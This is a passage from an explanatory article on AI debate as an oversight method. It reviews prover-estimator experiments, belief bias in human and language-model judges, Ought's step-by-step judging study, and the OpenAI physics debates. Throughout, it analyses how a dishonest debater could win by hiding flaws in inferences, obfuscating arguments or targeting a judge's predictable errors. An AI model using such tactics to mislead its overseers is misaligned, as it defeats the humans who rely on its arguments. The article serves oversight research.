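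The protocol also assumes the two debaters have similar abilities. A reader asked what would happen if the defender knew where the flaw was and the estimator didn't. Irving replied that the debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that letting the estimator see the defender's reasoning or context should stop the defender from hiding things. If the defender were a stronger or very different model, it could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against.

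### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The defender claimed that a particular answer was correct and broke this claim into subclaims. The estimator gave each subclaim a probability, and larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the leaves by majority vote.

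Neither the estimator nor the defender learned much. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The defender barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%, and the leaf had no direct connection to the subclaim above it. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days and didn't fix the problem.

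Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what language models learn through reinforcement learning, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their results don't establish this because, as they acknowledge, the models were small, the debates were shallow and the decompositions were weakly supervised. If the defender can't write relevant subclaims, the experiment can't test whether the protocol rewards honest ones. On the other hand, the estimator didn't become reliable even though training compared its probabilities with a verdict on each subclaim, which is more help than the theory gives it.

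The experiment also doesn't show whether the protocol stops obfuscation, because Guan and Hou didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws or otherwise measure obfuscation. They suggest training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, then restricting subclaims to a few standard forms, and testing deep arguments with hidden flaws only once training is stable.

Larger experiments have mostly avoided the problem. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, the judge could read every solution in full, and a model could get credit for a right answer with bad reasoning. Irving has said that most experiments since 2018 lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team hoped to build datasets for this purpose.

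Jacob Pfau proposed one such dataset in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem *X*, but the judge doesn't, and the question is whether that proof uses theorem *Y*. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

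## How well judges check inferences and premises

Every protocol so far ends with a judge ruling on one statement, and the guarantees hold only if the ruling is right. To rule correctly in an inference dispute, the judge must ignore whether the parent claim sounds true, which is hard for people and for many language models.

A judge can make four kinds of mistake, and each one lets the wrong debater win:

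| The judge's mistake | About an inference | About a premise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting something wrong | A dishonest defender wins with true subclaims that don't establish its claim | A dishonest defender wins with a false subclaim |
| Rejecting something right | An honest defender loses to "that does not follow" | An honest defender loses to the denial of a fact |

A judge's average accuracy can mislead because the debaters choose which of these abilities to test. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of false premises and 40% of bad inferences. A dishonest defender who knows this will keep its subclaims true, put the fault in the inference and win 40% of the time. Teaching the judge to check facts better wouldn't lower that rate. A dishonest challenger can likewise raise whichever kind of objection the judge is more likely to uphold by mistake.

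### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) ran the standard experiments, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic short passages on topics such as police dogs and smoking. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to say whether a particular conclusion followed. They were told to assume that everything in the passage was true, as a judge must in an inference dispute.

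For example, suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which sounds false. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although this is obviously true. Both premises would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

The table shows how many students accepted each kind of argument:

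| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Logic did affect the students' judgments, since they accepted far more valid than invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. But in all three experiments, they accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. If debate judges behaved like this, training would reward a defender more for a plausible claim with a bad argument than for a surprising claim with a good one.

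The believable conclusions in these experiments were true, so a student who accepted a bad argument for one still ended up with a true belief. In a debate, a dishonest defender would use a false conclusion that sounds true. That should mislead a judge in the same way, since the judge doesn't know the conclusion is false.

In the second experiment, one group saw only the two premises and did no better than the others, so the long passages didn't cause the errors. In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues told the students to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed logically from the passage. The students were still right about 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 43% when they conflicted, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the task. In 1992, Newstead and colleagues reported some success in removing the bias with instructions that stressed logical necessity. *Debiasing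 by instruction* describes a later attempt, but the bias persisted in its first experiment.

In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers, and their explanations suggest why the two mistakes need different remedies. For the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises accepted it, compared with 5 of the 23 who didn't. But for the invalid argument with a believable conclusion, 13 of the 17 who mentioned both premises still accepted it. Paying attention to the premises seems to have helped students accept the valid argument, but not notice that the other was invalid. This evidence is only suggestive, because students may have made up some of the explanations after deciding on their answers.

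One explanation Evans and colleagues consider is that an invalid conclusion can be consistent with the premises. Nothing in the passage about cigarettes contradicts "some addictive things are not cigarettes", so people may go by what they believe. To reject the argument, they have to imagine a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A challenger could describe that situation for them. The students had no challenger, so the experiments show how badly people judge inferences without help, and a debate might improve on this considerably.

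#### Worse reasoning or a greater willingness to agree

Researchers disagree about how belief affects reasoning. People might reason less carefully about conclusions they already believe, or they might reason equally well about believable and unbelievable conclusions but need less convincing to accept the believable ones. Pooled data from later experiments favour the second explanation, at least on average, though people differ in how belief affects them.

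*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) tried to separate the two explanations. In its first two experiments, people saw two syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) side by side and had to choose the valid one. A tendency to say yes too readily doesn't help when exactly one answer is right. These experiments found no evidence of belief bias.

This is a reason to have judges compare arguments, as they do under OpenAI's symmetrical rules and with the meta-debate question. When the defender lists its implication claim, the judge instead accepts or rejects a single inference, and a judge who is too willing to agree will accept too many. But judges in a debate may not be comparing the arguments alone, because the debaters usually defend different answers, and one answer often sounds more plausible than the other.

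### Judging one step at a time

Judges also accept bad arguments for conclusions they have no opinion about, so belief bias can't explain every mistake. The best evidence for this comes from *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020).

An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A different expert chose quotations to rebut each step. The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw one step without the rest of the argument. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, while others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations.

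The judges had no useful prior beliefs about these claims. When they saw only the main claim, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to guess, they got 20 of 51 right.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At least four judges assessed every step. An argument passed only if every step in it passed, so a single weak step was enough to sink it. The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates:

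- With the settings that worked best for the full arguments, 10 of the 24 true claims passed and 1 of the 25 false claims did. This is an accuracy of 69%.
- With a simpler rule, under which a step passed if the 25th percentile of its estimates was above 50%, 12 true claims failed and 9 false claims passed.

The researchers chose the first settings after seeing the data, so the 69% is probably too high. With three other combinations of settings, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. They also couldn't show that arguments with subclaims worked better than arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim.

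#### What the judges missed

The nine false claims that passed are the most useful part of the experiment for recursive debate. In eight cases, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic view of history. There was no subclaim that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, and the judges overlooked this.

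The expert writing the rebuttal couldn't point it out either, because rebuttals had to consist of quotations from the review, and none of these could be used to state that the subclaims left the question open. OpenAI's honest debaters had much the same problem when they could dispute only the individual claims of a misleading argument. Ought proposed letting people write rebuttals in their own words but hadn't tested this. Ought's experiment therefore shows a fault that an inference challenge could expose, but not whether judges would have understood the challenge.

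Other mistakes were about subclaims and their evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look likely. The full review showed that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but this information was scattered through the text and a rebuttal could contain only 200 characters. Permission to dispute the inference wouldn't have been enough, because the challenger needed more room for evidence.

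The 12 true claims that failed are harder to blame on the judges. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to eight of these failures. Some reviewers also made their point indirectly, for example by describing a series of scenes that together make a film sound good, without saying so in any one sentence. An honest defender who has to divide such evidence into small steps can lose even if every judge is careful.

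#### Why one bad ruling is enough

A recursive debate asks the judge to rule on only one step. Whether this is safer for an honest defender than having every step judged depends on how well the challenger can predict the judge's errors. The full arguments in Ought's experiment had 4.2 steps on average. If the judge had an independent 15% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, about half of all sound arguments would contain at least one step the judge would reject, since 1 − 0.85^4.2 is about 0.49. A challenger who picked a step at random would beat an honest defender 15% of the time, while one who could predict which step the judge would wrongly reject would win about half the time.

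Ought didn't report separate error rates for the two questions, but the individual judgments are public, so somebody could calculate the rates. The full arguments contained 49 steps from subclaims to a main claim and 158 from quotations to a subclaim. The comparison would still be imperfect, because nobody in the experiment simply checked a fact. The judges who assessed subclaims also took the quotations as given and decided what followed from them.

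### The physics debates at OpenAI

The OpenAI debates were closer to the real task, since judges who didn't understand the subject heard from two opponents. Barnes and colleagues report no accuracy figure and don't claim to have reached their target of more than 90% correct answers within ten minutes.

The team had first planned a more conventional experiment. Debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. They would then compare the workers' accuracy with how well judges did before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers tried to finish as quickly as possible, and better judges who could question the debaters still weren't reliable.

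The team dropped the baselines and adopted the 90% target, partly because the target was quicker to test. If honest debaters had a large, systematic advantage, a few debates would show whether a new rule was obviously failing. The team mostly ran these debates internally, since the rules still had many faults that were easy to find. This is a sensible way to improve a protocol, but it doesn't reliably measure judges' accuracy. Even if judges got every answer right, the team would need 29 independent debates to rule out an accuracy of 90% or less with 95% confidence.

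Barnes and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by looking for questions that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could reliably answer, with no single decisive argument and little mathematics. The debaters also had to understand the answer. One question about slinkies did not meet this requirement because videos clearly showed what happened, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation.

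For later debates, Barnes and Christiano used only judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They also added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and could settle what the original problem meant without seeing the debate.

These judges are good for testing an inference challenge because they can reason but don't know the facts. They should be better at deciding what follows from a statement about pressure than at deciding whether the statement is true. Barnes and Christiano report no figures for disputes over inferences or premises, or for how often judges ruled correctly on the meta-debate question.

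Better judges wouldn't have solved every problem. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Playing the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. A judge would have had to weigh one whole argument against the other, which the recursive rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

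Obfuscated arguments like this one seemed possible for every physics question the team had studied, so nobody has shown that these rules can meet the 90% target.

### Language models as judges

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models, like people, let an argument's subject matter affect their judgment of its logic. In a 2024 experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues, models choosing between plausible and implausible conclusions tended to pick the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises. Work from 2025 extended the finding from syllogisms to several other rules of inference.

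*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did better when logic agreed with intuition. It also reports that the models were much better at formal structure than at judging whether a statement was plausible in ordinary language, the opposite of the usual human pattern. A model may therefore judge inferences better than most people do and still favour believable conclusions.

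This may have a mechanical cause. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes 2025 research that traced syllogistic reasoning inside a model to a three-stage circuit. Other attention heads, components that pass information between parts of a text, carried beliefs about the world and could interfere with the circuit. If this is the cause, the model can work out what follows from the premises, but those beliefs get mixed into its answer.

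#### A competition about content effects

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, made this problem one of its tasks for 2026. The data consist of 960 syllogisms, with labels for whether each is valid and whether it is believable. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* explains, the score combines accuracy with the content effect (CE), which is zero when believability has no influence on the answers:

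score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

The penalty is severe if CE is in percentage points. A system with 95% accuracy scores 95 if it has no content effect, but about 56 if the effect is one point. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) criticises the score for this reason. In a small test, a few answers can produce a content effect by chance, so a system that is accurate and nearly unbiased may rank far too low.

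That entry used Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. When it judged syllogisms unaided, it showed a high content effect and limited ability. It was more useful for translating the syllogisms into logical formulas, which a theorem prover then checked. Much larger models might not need this help.

The accuracy score also doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept invalid arguments or reject valid ones, which a debate designer needs to know. Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate on an equal mixture of valid and invalid arguments. One accepts every valid argument and 40% of the invalid ones, so dishonest defenders can win 40% of their inference disputes. The other rejects every invalid argument and 40% of the valid ones, so honest defenders can lose 40% of theirs.

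AI judges can be very lenient. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments up to 2024, mentions an AI judge that heard a single AI system argue for an answer and accepted the answer about 90% of the time, although it was wrong in half the cases. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often in such a test, its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

#### Hiding the subject matter

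Hiding what an argument is about can also reduce content effects. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a method that converts each syllogism to its logical structure before judging it, and reports that this substantially reduces content effects while keeping accuracy high. The argument about cigarettes becomes "no A are B, and some C are B, so some A are not C", which contains nothing the judge has beliefs about.

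A debate could do the same with some inference disputes. If *X* replaced "prime", the defender who counts 11 twice would be arguing that there are 5 *X*s from 1 to 11 and 4 from 11 to 20, so there are 9 up to 20. A judge who doesn't know what an *X* is can't be influenced by whether 9 sounds right, but can still see that both ranges contain 11.

Replacing words with letters wouldn't work for the iceberg example. If "displacement" becomes *X*, the judge can no longer tell whether a larger *X* makes the water spill over. Most arguments in ordinary language depend on what their words mean, so the defender would have to add those meanings as premises before hiding the words. That might be worth doing for a crucial step, since it exposes missing premises. But it would make the list of premises longer, and the judge would still need to know the subject if the challenger disputed one of the new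 premises.

### Inferences compared with premises

None of these studies measures how often the same judges wrongly accept and wrongly reject both inferences and factual premises. Evans et al. and the SemEval competition tested only inferences. Ought asked about two kinds of step but combined the results. There is therefore no good estimate of whether it is safer for a debate to end on an inference or on a premise.

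The evidence weakens the idea that inference disputes are easy for a judge who doesn't know the subject. Such a judge can decide whether a conclusion follows without looking anything up, but may accept it because it is believable or fail to notice that something is missing. A premise may need evidence the judge doesn't have, as with the film about activists. But if the debaters can narrow the dispute to a software version number or a clause in a lease, the judge only has to look it up. How hard a dispute is to judge probably depends more on the particular statement the debaters end on than on whether it is an inference or a premise.

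No published experiment appears to have compared debates where the opponent can dispute an inference separately from a premise with debates where it can't. The research covered in *Empirical Progress on Debate* mostly compares debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In one experiment, competitive debaters from New York University argued about short stories that the judges hadn't read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Later experiments with AI debaters on similar tasks also favoured debate, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. But when researchers at DeepMind tried debate on questions without a text to quote from, using a weaker model as the judge, they found no benefit.

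The missing experiment would need to include true claims as well as false ones. If a challenger can dispute only premises, a defender with true subclaims and a bad inference should win almost every time, so letting the challenger dispute the inference can only help with those arguments. But it can hurt honest defenders, who can now lose when a judge wrongly rejects a sound inference.

Let *f* be the share of arguments that have true subclaims but a bad inference, and suppose the rest are sound. If the challenger always disputes the inference, the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the sound ones. Assuming that the judge makes no mistakes about premises, the inference challenge reduces the total number of wrong verdicts when

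*f* × (1 − *a*) > (1 − *f*) × *r*.

With a good judge, for whom *a* and *r* are both 10%, the challenge helps whenever more than 10% of the arguments have a bad inference. In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, students accepted 66% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected 38% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. If every false claim were believable and every true one unbelievable, the challenge would reduce wrong verdicts by judges like these only if more than about 53% of the arguments had a bad inference. A challenger who explains the gap in the inference, and a defender who can answer, should improve both rates, but nobody has measured by how much.
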